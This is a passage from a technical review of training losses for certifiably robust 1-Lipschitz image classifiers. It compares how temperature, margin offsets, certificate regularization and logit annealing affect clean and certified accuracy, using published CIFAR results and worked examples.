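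Clean accuracy rises with s throughout, but certified accuracy at each radius rises and then falls. The best s is 2 at radius 36/255, 1 at radius 72/255 and 0.5 at radius 108/255. The three-point example showed the same pattern, with a low s helping only at a large radius. Because of this rise and fall, not every temperature puts a network on the front. For example, the network trained at s = 0.25 is worse than the one at s = 0.5 in every column. If only radius 36/255 matters, the default s = 1 is also a poor choice, since s = 2 gives higher clean and certified accuracy.

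Certificates become looser as s rises. At s = 0.25, certified accuracy at 36/255 is 2.5 points below accuracy under attack, but at s = 8 the gap is almost 22 points. True robust accuracy lies between the two. Part of the fall in certified accuracy from s = 2 to s = 4 may therefore reflect looser certificates rather than a less robust network, especially as accuracy under attack still improves over that range. From s = 4 to s = 8, both accuracies fall.

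In unconstrained networks, temperature affects accuracy mainly through the path of training. In 1-Lipschitz networks, the final value seems to matter most. Béthune and colleagues trained 12 networks on Fashion-MNIST, keeping s constant for 200 epochs and then gradually doubling or halving it over the next 200. The networks moved along the front as s changed, and their final positions depended on the final s rather than the initial one. One network went from s = 1 to s = 2 and another from s = 4 to s = 2. They reached validation accuracies of 77.5% and 77.2% and made the same prediction on 93.5% of the validation images, so they must have shared most of their errors. The networks trained at the highest logit scales needed more epochs to reach the front. In a further experiment, larger networks moved the whole front towards higher accuracy and robustness, which changing the temperature cannot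 do.

The same setting also works beyond whole-image classification. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a paper on networks that label every pixel, uses a high logit scale to compare the accuracy of Lipschitz and ordinary building blocks, and otherwise uses the temperature to obtain useful certificates at an acceptable accuracy. The object detector *LipSSD* predicts the position of each object as well as its class, and applies the temperature only to the classification part of the loss. This restriction makes sense because rescaling the coordinates of a box moves the box, while rescaling all the logits leaves the predicted class unchanged.

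### What a fixed Lipschitz constant costs

Chiron and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a modern architecture. *LiST* is mainly about choosing L automatically, but its baselines include ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with L fixed at values from 1 to 128. These networks trained for about 2,200 epochs, as many as the automatic method needed. The results below are averages over three runs, with all standard deviations below half a point. Chiron and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, at radius 0.5, more than three times the radius of the certified figures. The last two columns are calculated from their results and the certificate formula.

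| L | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | AutoAttack at 0.5 | Share of correct predictions certified | Margin needed for 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% | 89% | 0.20 |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% | 79% | 0.80 |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% | 55% | 3.2 |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% | 36% | 6.4 |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% | 1% | 25.6 |

The network with L = 4 has clean accuracy 15 points higher than the one with L = 1, certified accuracy 6 points higher and accuracy under attack 4 points higher. At these radii, the default L = 1, which is equivalent to training a 1-Lipschitz network at temperature 1, therefore reduces both accuracy and robustness rather than trading one for the other.

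The fifth column shows how this can happen. Certified accuracy is clean accuracy multiplied by the share of correct predictions with a large enough radius. Raising L from 1 to 4 lowers that share from 89% to 79%, but clean accuracy rises enough that certified accuracy still increases. At L = 1 the network misclassifies more than a third of the test images, and none of these can count toward certified accuracy.

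Above L = 4, clean accuracy trades off against certified accuracy, and the trade-off steadily worsens. Raising L from 4 to 16 adds 7 points of clean accuracy and loses 15 points of certified accuracy. Raising it from 32 to 128 adds less than 2 points and loses 30. The last column suggests why. A larger L requires a proportionally larger margin for the same radius, but increasing the margin beyond a certain size barely reduces the cross-entropy. If the correct logit leads all nine others by 6.4, the loss is about 0.015 and the gradient is weak. At L = 32, this lead is only just enough for a radius of 36/255. At L = 128, the same radius requires a lead of 25.6, and the loss provides almost no gradient toward it.

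The network with L = 128 has a certified accuracy of only 0.8%, but it classified almost a third of the test images correctly under AutoAttack at the much larger radius of 0.5. An unconstrained ResNet-18 with 93.0% clean accuracy classified only 0.3% correctly under the same attack. Unless AutoAttack missed a great many adversarial examples, the certificate at L = 128 is very loose. One possible reason is that L is only an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The bound would be loose if, for example, the shortcuts around each block are not scaled up along with the convolutions.

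Networks without a certificate can also do better under attack. Chiron and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-18 on adversarial examples and obtained 87.0% clean accuracy and 61.9% under AutoAttack. The Lipschitz network with similar clean accuracy, at L = 32, reached 41.9% under AutoAttack. However, both AutoAttack figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and only the Lipschitz network also has a certified lower bound.

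L = 4 may not be the right setting in general, because the sweep covers one architecture on one dataset, the input scale is unknown, and a larger test radius would favor a smaller L. But L = 4 is equivalent to t = 1/4, the temperature in Prach and Lampert's main setting. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) later used the same temperature, with an offset of about 0.4. According to that paper, 1-Lipschitz networks generally seem to have more trouble fitting their training data than generalizing from it. If that is right, a moderately higher logit scale helps because it directs the limited slope towards the inputs that the network still gets wrong.

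## The offset and the margin it asks for

A high logit scale focuses training on misclassified inputs, but it also removes most of the gradient from inputs that the network classifies correctly by a narrow margin. At t = 1/20, an input with margin 0.2 has only 2% of the full gradient in the two-class case, although 0.2 is barely enough to certify a radius of 36/255. The offset u compensates by making the gradient fade at a margin of u instead of zero.

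### A tie at margin u

Subtracting u from the correct logit reduces its lead over every rival by u. If the correct class leads its closest rival by exactly u, the two adjusted logits are equal, so the loss treats that margin as ordinary cross-entropy treats a tie. A certified radius of ε requires a margin of √2·L·ε, so for L = 1 the offset u = √2·ε puts the tie at exactly that margin. Brau and colleagues give this offset as a typical value. With a single output f(x), the corresponding offset is ε.

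The loss also bounds how many training inputs miss the target. If an input's margin is at most u, at least one of the exponentials in the loss is 1 or more, so the loss on that input is at least t·log 2. No loss is negative, and therefore

share of training inputs with margin at most u ≤ average loss / (t · log 2)

At t = 1/4, an average loss of 0.05 guarantees that at most 29% of the training inputs lack the desired radius. Without an offset, the same inequality bounds only the share of training errors. The bound doesn't extend to test inputs. The offset applies only during training, because subtracting it requires knowing the correct class.

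### From a growing offset to a fixed one

The offset goes back to the Lipschitz-margin training of Tsuzuku and colleagues. The user chooses a radius c, and the training program adds √2·c·L to the logit of every wrong class. This has the same effect as subtracting that amount from the correct logit, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

Tsuzuku and colleagues train unconstrained networks, which could meet a fixed offset just by enlarging their logits, leaving the certified radii unchanged. They therefore estimate an upper bound on L at every training step, so that the offset doubles if the logits double. The estimate is differentiable, so gradient descent can also reduce the loss by lowering L directly.

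Writing the logits as z = L·f, where f is 1-Lipschitz, shows what L does in this loss:

loss = log( 1 + Σ exp( L · (f_j − f_c + √2·c) ) )

This is the loss of a 1-Lipschitz network with offset √2·c and logit scale L. The logit scale is therefore learned, and a large c can drive it to zero. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that constant functions become optimal when c is extremely large. With two classes and a fixed f, the loss is convex in L, and its slope at L = 0 is half the amount by which √2·c exceeds the average margin of f. If no 1-Lipschitz function has an average margin above √2·c, then L = 0 minimizes the loss and the network's output is the same for every input.

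In one experiment with a small network, Lipschitz-margin training raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. Part of the gain came from a tighter estimate of L, which was only 1.4 times the steepest slope found, instead of 40 times. Tsuzuku and colleagues also trained a 16-layer residual network on photographs of house numbers. Clean accuracy was 96.4%, compared with 98.3% under ordinary weight decay, while accuracy under an attack of length 0.5 rose from 21.0% to 55.1%. The certificates were much weaker, with a median radius of about 0.03. Changing the architecture and setting c = 0.1 raised the median above 0.08 but lowered clean accuracy to 86%.

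Later methods kept the growing offset but applied it differently. GloRo adds an extra class whose score is the highest rival logit plus √2·L·ε, and EMMA adjusts the offset separately for each rival class. Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants*, tested GloRo on two interlocking crescents of points. When they set ε too high, the network learned an almost straight decision boundary. This resembles the collapse towards a constant function in the calculation above.

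Prach and Lampert use networks that have L ≤ 1 by construction and cannot inflate their margins, so the offset can stay fixed. They set the offset u to √2, which corresponds to a radius of 1. Because L can no longer act as the logit scale, they also add a temperature to the loss.

### How the offset and the temperature interact

With the factor t in front, the loss on an input with margin m lies between two simple expressions, where K is the number of classes:

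max(0, u − m) ≤ ℓ ≤ max(0, u − m) + t · log K

As t goes to 0 with u fixed, both sides approach max(0, u − m), the multiclass hinge loss. This loss is zero when the margin m is at least u and otherwise equals the shortfall, u − m. Brau and colleagues accordingly describe the loss of Tsuzuku and colleagues as a smooth version of the hinge loss.

The offset also fixes a defect in the earlier limit max(0, −m), which is zero even for a function that outputs 0 everywhere. For u > 0, that function has a hinge loss of u on every input. The loss is now zero only if every training input has a certified radius of at least ε. This requires inputs of different classes to be at least 2ε apart, since regions certified for different classes cannot overlap.

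At a positive temperature, the hinge's sharp corner becomes a gradual transition. In the two-class case, the size of the gradient with respect to the margin is

σ( (u − m) / t )

where σ is again the logistic function. For u = √2, t = 1/4 and m = 0.5, the argument is (1.414 − 0.5) / 0.25 = 3.66, which gives 0.975. The table compares this setting with two losses that have no offset.

| Margin m | Certified radius | Gradient at t = 1, u = 0 | Gradient at t = 1/4, u = 0 | Gradient at t = 1/4, u = √2 |
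|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.997 |
| 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.975 |
| √2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.414 | 0.12 | 0.0003 | 0.09 |

Prach and Lampert chose t = 1/4 because, with the offset, it keeps the gradient close to 1 for margins below 1/2. Neither loss without an offset does this. At t = 1 the gradient starts low and declines slowly, and at t = 1/4 it has nearly vanished well before the margin reaches √2.

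With ten classes, the gradient fades at a larger margin than with two because all nine rivals contribute. If the rivals' logits are equal, the gradient on the correct logit falls to one half at a margin of u + t·log 9, which is 1.96 in the main setting. At a margin of 2, it is still 0.46, compared with 0.09 for two classes. The temperature therefore affects where the gradient fades as well as how gradually.

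A small offset has little effect at a high temperature. For example, u = 0.2 is the margin needed for a radius of 36/255. With this offset and t = 1, the two-class gradient falls only from 0.55 at margin 0 to 0.45 at margin 0.4, so inputs on either side of the target get nearly the same gradient. At t = 1/20, the gradient falls from 0.98 to 0.02 over the same range.

Losch and colleagues criticize earlier margin losses for this reason. With the scale of the logistic function fixed, many training inputs remain inside the margin that the loss is meant to enforce. Their own two-class loss divides the network's score by its Lipschitz constant and subtracts the target radius ε. It then chooses the temperature from a probability p:

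t = ε / log( (1 − p) / p )

With the offset included, p is the probability that the loss assigns to the correct class for an input exactly on the decision boundary. Raising p makes the loss more tolerant of inputs that fall short of the margin. Losch and colleagues give an example with ε = 0.15 and p = 0.001, so t is about 0.022 and u/t is about 6.9. Prach and Lampert's setting has u/t = 5.7, which corresponds to p = 0.0035. Losch and colleagues report that changing the temperature without dividing by the Lipschitz constant did not alter this tolerance. This is probably because a network whose Lipschitz constant is free can rescale its logits to compensate.

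The opposite limit keeps t fixed and makes u much larger than any margin the network can reach. The 1 inside the logarithm then hardly matters, and the loss is approximately

ℓ ≈ u − ( z_c − t · log Σ exp( z_j / t ) )

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. The offset is now only an added constant, so increasing it further has no effect on training. With two classes, the loss is u − m. Every input is pulled with full force whatever its margin, as in the Wasserstein objective. A very large offset therefore does not make a constant function optimal here, as it does when training can also choose L.

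With more classes, the logarithm is a smooth version of the largest rival logit. If t is small, minimizing the loss increases the correct class's lead over its strongest rival, which determines the certificate. Using a low logit scale without an offset instead increases the lead over the average logit. A large offset at a low temperature is therefore the better way to maximize the average certified radius when there are many classes. However, the resulting loss never saturates, like the Wasserstein objective.

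### The sweep by Prach and Lampert

Prach and Lampert tested different offsets on CIFAR-10 with AOL-Small, the smallest of their three networks, and changed the temperature in proportion to the offset. AOL stands for "almost-orthogonal Lipschitz", their name for the rescaled layers. The third and fourth columns below are calculated from their settings.

| Offset u | Temperature t | Equivalent L = 1/t | Target radius u/√2 | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified at 1 |
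|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √2/16 | 1/64 | 64 | 0.0625 | **79.8%** | 45.3% | 16.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| √2/4 | 1/16 | 16 | 0.25 | 77.4% | **63.0%** | 47.6% | 33.0% | 2.5% |
| √2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 | 70.4% | 62.6% | **55.0%** | **47.9%** | 22.2% |
| 4√2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 59.8% | 55.5% | 50.9% | 46.5% | **30.8%** |
| 16√2 | 4 | 1/4 | 16 | 48.2% | 45.2% | 42.2% | 39.4% | 28.6% |

Prach and Lampert conclude that varying the offset is an easy way to choose between clean accuracy and robustness at a given radius. But u/t is 4√2 in every row, so all five losses have the form

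ℓ = t · CE( softmax( z/t − 4√2·y ) )

The offset applied to the scaled logits z/t is always 4√2. A temperature of t acts as a Lipschitz constant of 1/t, so the experiment is equivalent to training networks with Lipschitz constants of 64, 16, 4, 1 and 1/4 on the same loss. It therefore varies the Lipschitz constant and does not isolate the effect of the offset.

The results follow the same pattern as the temperature sweeps without an offset. Clean accuracy rises with L throughout, while certified accuracy at each radius rises and then falls. The best L is lower for larger radii, and the network with L = 1/4 does worse than the one with L = 1 in every column. Differences of less than a point mean little. Prach and Lampert report 69.8% clean accuracy and 62.0% certified accuracy at 36/255 in their main results for AOL-Small with u = √2 and t = 1/4, compared with 70.4% and 62.6% here. The networks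 with L = 16 and L = 4 are therefore practically tied at radius 36/255.

A network trained for a given radius is not necessarily the best one at that radius. At radius 1, the network trained for a radius of 4 certifies 30.8% of the test images, while the one trained for a radius of 1 certifies 22.2%. At radius 72/255 (about 0.28), the network trained for a radius of 1 beats the one trained for 0.25 by more than seven percentage points. The offset may need to exceed the margin wanted at test time because many inputs never reach the training target. But the temperature also changes between these networks, so this table is not enough to separate the two explanations.

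A comparison with Chiron and colleagues suggests that the offset makes a difference. Their ResNet-18 with L = 16, trained without an offset, certified 55% of its correct predictions at 36/255. AOL-Small with the equivalent of L = 16 certified 81%, but its clean accuracy was eight points lower. The two networks differ in architecture and training, and perhaps in the scale of their inputs, so the offset may explain only part of the gap.

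### Changing the offset alone

The earlier example with three inputs at −1, 0 and 4 shows what the offset can do at a fixed temperature. If b is again the score of the middle input, the loss with offset u is lowest where

0.5 · σ( s·(b + u) ) = 0.1 · σ( −s·(b + 1 − u) ) + 0.4 · σ( −s·(b + 4 − u) )

Solving this equation at s = 4, or t = 1/4, gives the following results. As before, the certified radius is the absolute score.

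| Offset u | Score at −1 | Score at 0 | Score at 4 | Clean accuracy | Certified at radius 0.25 | Certified at radius 1 | Certified at radius 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | −0.73 | 3.27 | 100% | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | −0.90 | 3.10 | 100% | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | −0.35 | −1.35 | 2.65 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| 2 | −0.94 | −1.94 | 2.06 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Up to u = 1, raising the offset has much the same effect as lowering the logit scale. Both make the function misclassify the small group at −1 and widen the radius of the large group next to it. At u = 2, both large groups have scores close to the target of 2, and certified accuracy at radius 1.9 is 90%. Without an offset, the score at 0 never falls below −1.70, whatever the value of s, so at most 40% of the data is certified at that radius. The offset and the logit scale are therefore not interchangeable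 in principle, though this example can't show how much the difference matters for images.

Few published experiments vary the offset while holding the temperature fixed. Experiments with the hinge loss come closest, because the hinge is the limit t → 0 and its margin is an offset. Béthune and colleagues list it among the losses whose parameters trade accuracy for robustness, along with cross-entropy and a loss that combines the hinge with the Wasserstein objective. Changing the hinge's margin can therefore trade accuracy for robustness at a fixed temperature. This does not show whether adding an offset to cross-entropy improves on a well-chosen temperature.

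*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) addresses that question for networks that are 1-Lipschitz in a different distance, the largest change to any single input value. Its ablation compares the hinge loss, cross-entropy with a logit scale, and cross-entropy with a logit scale and a threshold subtracted from the correct logit. The combined loss did better than either of the others. The paper's explanation is that cross-entropy works better early in training, when these networks still have a large Lipschitz constant, and the hinge loss works better later, when they are almost 1-Lipschitz. This is evidence that an offset can help, but the paper lists hyperparameters separately for each loss, so the temperature may also have changed.

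The most relevant search is in Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. They tuned a loss that also weakens the gradient on confident predictions, trying four temperatures from 0.25 to 1 and six offsets from 0.5 to 3 on CIFAR-100. They chose t = 0.75 and u = 2, but their tables show only the effect of the third parameter, which controls that weakening. In further experiments with the same type of network, they used u = 2√2, which they attribute to an implementation oversight. They kept this value because it worked well, but report no direct comparison with u = 2.

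By the usual formula, these two offsets correspond to radii of about 1.4 and 2, although the largest radius in their tests is 108/255, or 0.42. Lai and colleagues plotted the margins of networks trained with three different losses, and no training input had a margin above 2.0, so such networks would not reach an offset of 2√2, or 2.83. With this offset and t = 0.75, the gradient of the plain two-class loss at a margin of 2 would still be 75% of its maximum. At such settings, the offset mainly determines how strongly training keeps widening margins that are already large, rather than the radius that the network will certify.

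## Certificate regularization and logit annealing

An offset in the loss sets a target margin, and the gradient on an input fades once the input reaches that margin. Singla and colleagues instead give every correctly classified input a reward that keeps growing with its certified radius. Lai and colleagues object that a 1-Lipschitz network cannot widen all its margins at once. Their own loss has almost no gradient on inputs whose margins are already wide.

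### A reward for the certified radius

Cross-entropy is not designed to maximize margins. Singla and colleagues argue that once the loss on an input becomes small, its gradient no longer widens the margin, even if the network has the capacity for a wider one. The certified radius of a 1-Lipschitz network is m/√2, so the simplest remedy is to subtract that quantity from the loss. They tried this first, which amounts to adding the Wasserstein objective to cross-entropy. The extra term penalized misclassified inputs so heavily that the radii of the correctly classified ones stayed small. They therefore restricted the term to correct predictions and called it certificate regularization:

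ℓ = CE( softmax(z) ) − γ · max(0, m/√2)

The coefficient γ sets the size of the reward. Some later papers write the term as γ·max(m, 0), which absorbs the √2 into γ.

In the two-class case, the size of the gradient with respect to the margin, or the pull for short, is σ(−m) for cross-entropy at t = 1. The regularizer adds a constant on one side of zero:

- for m < 0, the pull is σ(−m)
- for m > 0, the pull is σ(−m) + γ/√2

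With γ = 0.5, the regularizer adds a constant 0.354 to the gradient magnitude with respect to the margin when the margin is positive, so the total rises from 0.5 just below zero to 0.854 just above it. At a margin of 3, cross-entropy contributes 0.047 and the regularizer supplies 88% of the total. The regularizer only makes sense when the architecture fixes L, because an unconstrained network could increase the reward without limit by enlarging its logits, leaving the loss with no lower bound.

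The argument that cross-entropy stops widening margins fits unconstrained networks better than 1-Lipschitz ones. A margin of 0.6 is enough to certify a radius of 108/255. If the correct logit exceeds nine equal logits by 0.6, the cross-entropy gradient on it at t = 1 is still 83% of its maximum magnitude. If the training program first divides pixel values by about 0.25, the same radius requires a margin of about 2.4, and the gradient is still 45% of its maximum.

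The regularizer may help mainly because it acts on the strongest rival, the only rival that affects the certificate. Suppose the correct logit leads its strongest rival by 0.2 and eight others by 1. Cross-entropy pushes the correct logit up with a force of 0.790 and pushes the nine rivals down with the same total force, of which 0.172 falls on the strongest rival and 0.618 on the other eight together. With γ = 0.5, the regularizer adds 0.354 to both the upward force on the correct logit and the downward force on the strongest rival. The force on that rival roughly triples, to 0.525.

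### The jump at zero margin

The regularizer also changes which inputs training prioritizes. Cross-entropy alone always gives a misclassified input a larger gradient than a correctly classified one. With the regularizer at γ = 0.5, every correctly classified input with a margin below 1.76 gets a larger gradient than an input just on the wrong side of the boundary.

The example with three inputs at −1, 0 and 4 shows two consequences. As before, the groups at these inputs hold 10%, 50% and 40% of the data, the middle group has score b, and the other two have scores b + 1 and b + 4. With a single output, the certified radius is the absolute score, so the regularizer subtracts γ·max(0, y·f(x)).

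At s = 1 and γ = 0.5, the loss is lowest at b ≈ −1.90, compared with −1.49 without the regularizer. The network still misclassifies the small group at −1, and the regularizer gives no reward for that group to counter the pull of the larger ones. The two large groups have radii of 1.90 and 2.10, so certified accuracy at radius 1.9 is 90%. Changing the logit scale without an offset could not certify more than 40% at that radius.

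The loss also has a worse minimum at b ≈ 0.23, where the network misclassifies the middle group and accuracy is only 50%. Just above b = 0, cross-entropy pushes b down with a net force of 0.216, but the regularizer pushes it up with a force of 0.25. The regularizer rewards only correctly classified points, which at these values of b are the two positive groups, half the data. Gradient descent that starts above 0.23 therefore stops at this minimum. Cross-entropy with an offset can't have a second minimum in this example because it is convex in b.

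A real network has thousands of adjustable directions and noisy gradients, so training may escape such a trap. But the example shows that the jump can matter in training, because the reward can keep an input misclassified if correcting it would narrow the margins of inputs the network already classifies correctly.

### What the regularizer changed in practice

To choose γ, Singla and colleagues trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 and tested six values on 5,000 held-out training images. The second column below is calculated from γ.

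| γ | Extra pull γ/√2 | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 75.82% | 59.66% | 42.78% | 26.92% |
| 0.10 | 0.07 | 75.58% | 59.74% | 42.94% | 28.04% |
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 75.54% | 60.22% | 43.98% | 29.50% |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 75.30% | 60.08% | 45.36% | 31.88% |
| 0.75 | 0.53 | 74.14% | 60.36% | 46.08% | 33.44% |
| 1.00 | 0.71 | 73.86% | 60.30% | 46.80% | 34.60% |

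As γ increases, certified accuracy hardly changes at 36/255 but rises steadily at 108/255. Clean accuracy drops slightly for γ up to 0.5 and more for larger values. Singla and colleagues chose 0.5.

Their main experiments compare networks of eight depths, from 5 to 40 layers. The headline result for CIFAR-10 is a gain of 5.81 points at 108/255 for a loss of 0.29 points in clean accuracy. That comparison also includes a new activation function. The fairer test is between two networks that both have the new activation and differ only in the regularizer:

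| Dataset | Change in clean accuracy | Change at 36/255 | Change at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −1.2 to −0.6 | +0.3 to +1.1 | +4.3 to +5.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.9 to +0.7 | −0.2 to +0.8 | +0.7 to +1.7 |

For the 15-layer network used for the headline figures, the regularizer alone raised certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by 4.37 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.02 points. The benefit at a large radius is consistent across all eight depths on both datasets, but the loss of clean accuracy is greater than the headline figures suggest.

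It is unclear which γ these experiments used, since the paper gives 0.5 in its general settings and 0.1 in the description of each results table. The CIFAR-10 gains suggest 0.5. The five-layer network gained 4.99 points at 108/255, close to the 4.96 points for γ = 0.5 in the search and far above the 1.12 points for γ = 0.1. The gains on CIFAR-100 are smaller, perhaps because these networks misclassify about half the test images. If they also misclassify many training images, the regularizer acts on fewer of them.

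### Could temperature and offset do the same?

Lowering the logit scale also keeps the pull on wide margins from fading. At t = 4, the two-class pull is 0.49 at a margin of 0.2 and 0.32 at a margin of 3. But the pull is almost the same on both sides of a zero margin, and with many classes a low logit scale mainly increases the lead over the average rival. The regularizer instead gives more weight to inputs that are already correct and acts on the strongest rival. An offset at a low temperature also acts mainly on the strongest rival, but doesn't reduce the pull on misclassified inputs. In the three-point example, an offset of 2 at t = 1/4 moved b to −1.94, slightly further than the regularizer did.

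The published sweeps allow a rough comparison of cost, measured by the points gained at radius 108/255 for each point of clean accuracy lost on CIFAR-10:

| Change in the loss | Clean accuracy lost | Gained at 108/255 | Gain per point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularizer, γ from 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| Regularizer, γ from 0.5 to 1 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Logit scale from 4 to 2 (Béthune and colleagues) | 5.3 | 10.0 | 1.9 |
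| Logit scale from 2 to 1 (Béthune and colleagues) | 5.8 | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| Offset from √2/16 to √2/4, with temperature (Prach and Lampert) | 2.4 | 29.7 | 12 |
| Offset from √2/4 to √2, with temperature (Prach and Lampert) | 7.0 | 14.9 | 2.1 |

The regularizer's first step loses much less clean accuracy per point of certified accuracy gained than lowering the logit scale alone, but no less than the first step of Prach and Lampert, who changed offset and temperature together. This rate also depends heavily on the starting point. The network of Singla and colleagues starts at 26.9% certified accuracy at 108/255, which falls within the range covered by Prach and Lampert's first step, from 3.3% to 33.0%.

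The table can't settle the question because the networks differ, but it suggests that retuning the temperature and offset could have produced much of the gain. Singla and colleagues compared the regularizer only with plain cross-entropy, so their experiments don't rule this out.

### The annealed loss

A regularizer without a target rewards margins that no longer matter for the chosen test. Once an input's margin exceeds √2·L·ε, widening it further adds nothing to certified accuracy at radius ε. Lai and colleagues therefore reduce the loss on inputs with wide margins, so that the network can use its limited slope elsewhere. They call the result the logit annealing loss:

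ℓ = −t · (1 − p)^β · log p

Here p is the probability of the correct class in Prach and Lampert's loss, computed with the offset and temperature. The new factor (1 − p)^β comes from focal loss, a loss for object detection. The exponent β controls how quickly the loss decreases as p grows, and β = 0 gives their original loss. The default values are t = 0.75, u = 2 and β = 5.

In the two-class case, p = σ((m − u)/t), and differentiating with respect to the margin gives

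pull = (1 − p)^β · [ (1 − p) + β · p · log(1/p) ]

For a margin of 1 at the default settings, (m − u)/t is −1.333 and p is 0.209. The factor (1 − p)⁵ is 0.310 and the bracket is 0.791 + 1.635 = 2.426, so the pull is 0.753. The table compares this loss with the alternatives at four margins, using γ = 0.5 for the regularizer.

| Margin m | Cross-entropy, t = 1 | Cross-entropy, t = 4 | Cross-entropy with regularizer, t = 1 | Offset 2, t = 0.75, no annealing | Annealed loss |
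|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.0004 |

Only the ratios within a column matter much, because the learning rate can compensate for the overall size. The regularized loss has a larger gradient at margin 1 than for the misclassified input at margin −0.2, and its gradient at margin 3 is still 73% as large as at −0.2. The gradient of the annealed loss is practically zero at margin 3. It is largest at p ≈ 0.05, which corresponds to a margin of about −0.21 at the default settings, so the annealed loss acts most strongly on inputs that the network narrowly misclassifies.

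Much of this difference comes from the offset and temperature. Even without annealing (fifth column), the pull is stronger at narrow margins than at wide ones. A lower temperature can also make the pull fade at wide margins. At Prach and Lampert's main setting of t = 1/4 and u = √2, the pull at the same four margins is 1.00, 0.99, 0.84 and 0.002. Annealing mainly makes the pull fade sharply at a temperature where it would otherwise fade gradually.

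With many classes, the default annealing may have little effect. Lai and colleagues set u = 2√2 for the LipConvNets in their ablations, and CIFAR-100 has 99 rival classes. If all the rival logits are equal, an input with a margin of 2 has p ≈ 0.003. The pull on its correct logit is then 1.07, compared with 1.01 at a margin of zero, so it doesn't fade. If one rival logit is far above the others, the pull falls from 1.25 at a margin of zero to 0.59 at a margin of 2. Actual images lie between these extremes.

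### The objections to certificate regularization

Lai and colleagues give three reasons for replacing the regularizer. The first is that its gradient is discontinuous at a margin of zero, which they say makes optimization unstable. They plotted the loss as they moved a network's weights in two directions and found abrupt transitions where the regularizer switches on. The second minimum in the three-point example supports this concern.

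They also argue that the gradient goes to infinity as the probability p of the correct class approaches 1, so that confident inputs dominate each batch. This is true of the gradient with respect to p, which is what they plot, but not of the gradient with respect to the logits. In the two-class case at t = 1, the margin is m = log( p/(1 − p) ), so

dm/dp = 1 / ( p·(1 − p) )

This diverges as p approaches 1. But during training the gradient also passes through the softmax, which multiplies it by dp/dm = p·(1 − p). The two factors cancel, so the regularizer's gradient with respect to the margin stays at γ/√2 in magnitude for every correct prediction instead of growing without limit. Confident inputs can still account for much of the total gradient, because there may be many of them and their cross-entropy gradients shrink.

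Finally, they object that the regularizer tends to widen margins at the expense of clean accuracy. In Singla and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy did fall, by about one point. On CIFAR-100, it fell at five of the eight depths and rose at the other three.

### The capacity argument

Behind these objections is a claim that a Lipschitz network has too little capacity to give every input a wide margin. Lai and colleagues support it with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random labels of +1 and −1 on a given set of inputs. They also use the ramp loss, which is 1 for a margin of zero or less, 0 for a margin of at least τ, and decreases linearly in between. Their argument combines two standard facts:

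1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected ramp loss on new data exceeds the average ramp loss on n training inputs by at most 2R + 3·√( log(1/δ) / (2n) ), where R is the Rademacher complexity of the class after the ramp loss is applied.
2. The ramp loss is 1 on every error, so the expected ramp loss is at least the error rate P on new data.

Together these give

average ramp loss on the training set ≥ P − 2R − 3·√( log(1/δ) / (2n) )

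They add that R is at most L/(τ·n) times the sum of the lengths of the training inputs. A small L therefore makes R small and raises the lower bound on the ramp loss. The result also applies to the regularizer when its coefficient on the margin is 1/τ and τ is the largest margin in the training set. The average regularization term then equals the average ramp loss minus one, so it cannot fall below the same bound minus one.

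The inequality means that a network from a simple class can't have much better margins on its training set than its error rate on new data allows. If it misclassifies half of all new images and R is close to zero, its average ramp loss on the training set must be about one half or more. This doesn't imply that a Lipschitz network must have a high error rate. A simple class can fit an easy task with wide margins everywhere, and if P is zero, the right-hand side is negative and places no limit on the margins.

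The bound on R is also far too loose to be informative for images. The sum of the lengths divided by n is their average, so the bound does not shrink as the training set grows. A CIFAR-10 image with all 3,072 values at 0.5 has length 27.7. With L = 1 and τ = 2, images of that length give R ≤ 13.9. The right-hand side of the inequality is then at most P − 27.7, while the ramp loss is never below zero. The true complexity may be much smaller than the bound.

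A simpler argument supports the design better. Certified regions of different classes cannot overlap, so for L = 1, the margins of two inputs assigned to different classes and separated by a distance d can add up to at most √2·d. Once the sum reaches this limit, widening one margin narrows the other, whatever the network's size or the number of training inputs. The limit restricts margins only when the inputs are close together, so most inputs in a dataset may not face this trade-off.

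Lai and colleagues cite as empirical evidence that training margins did not exceed 2.0, even with a larger γ. This confirms that the regularizer could not widen margins indefinitely, but not why, since distances between images, the architecture and the optimizer could all impose such a ceiling.

### Three losses on the same network

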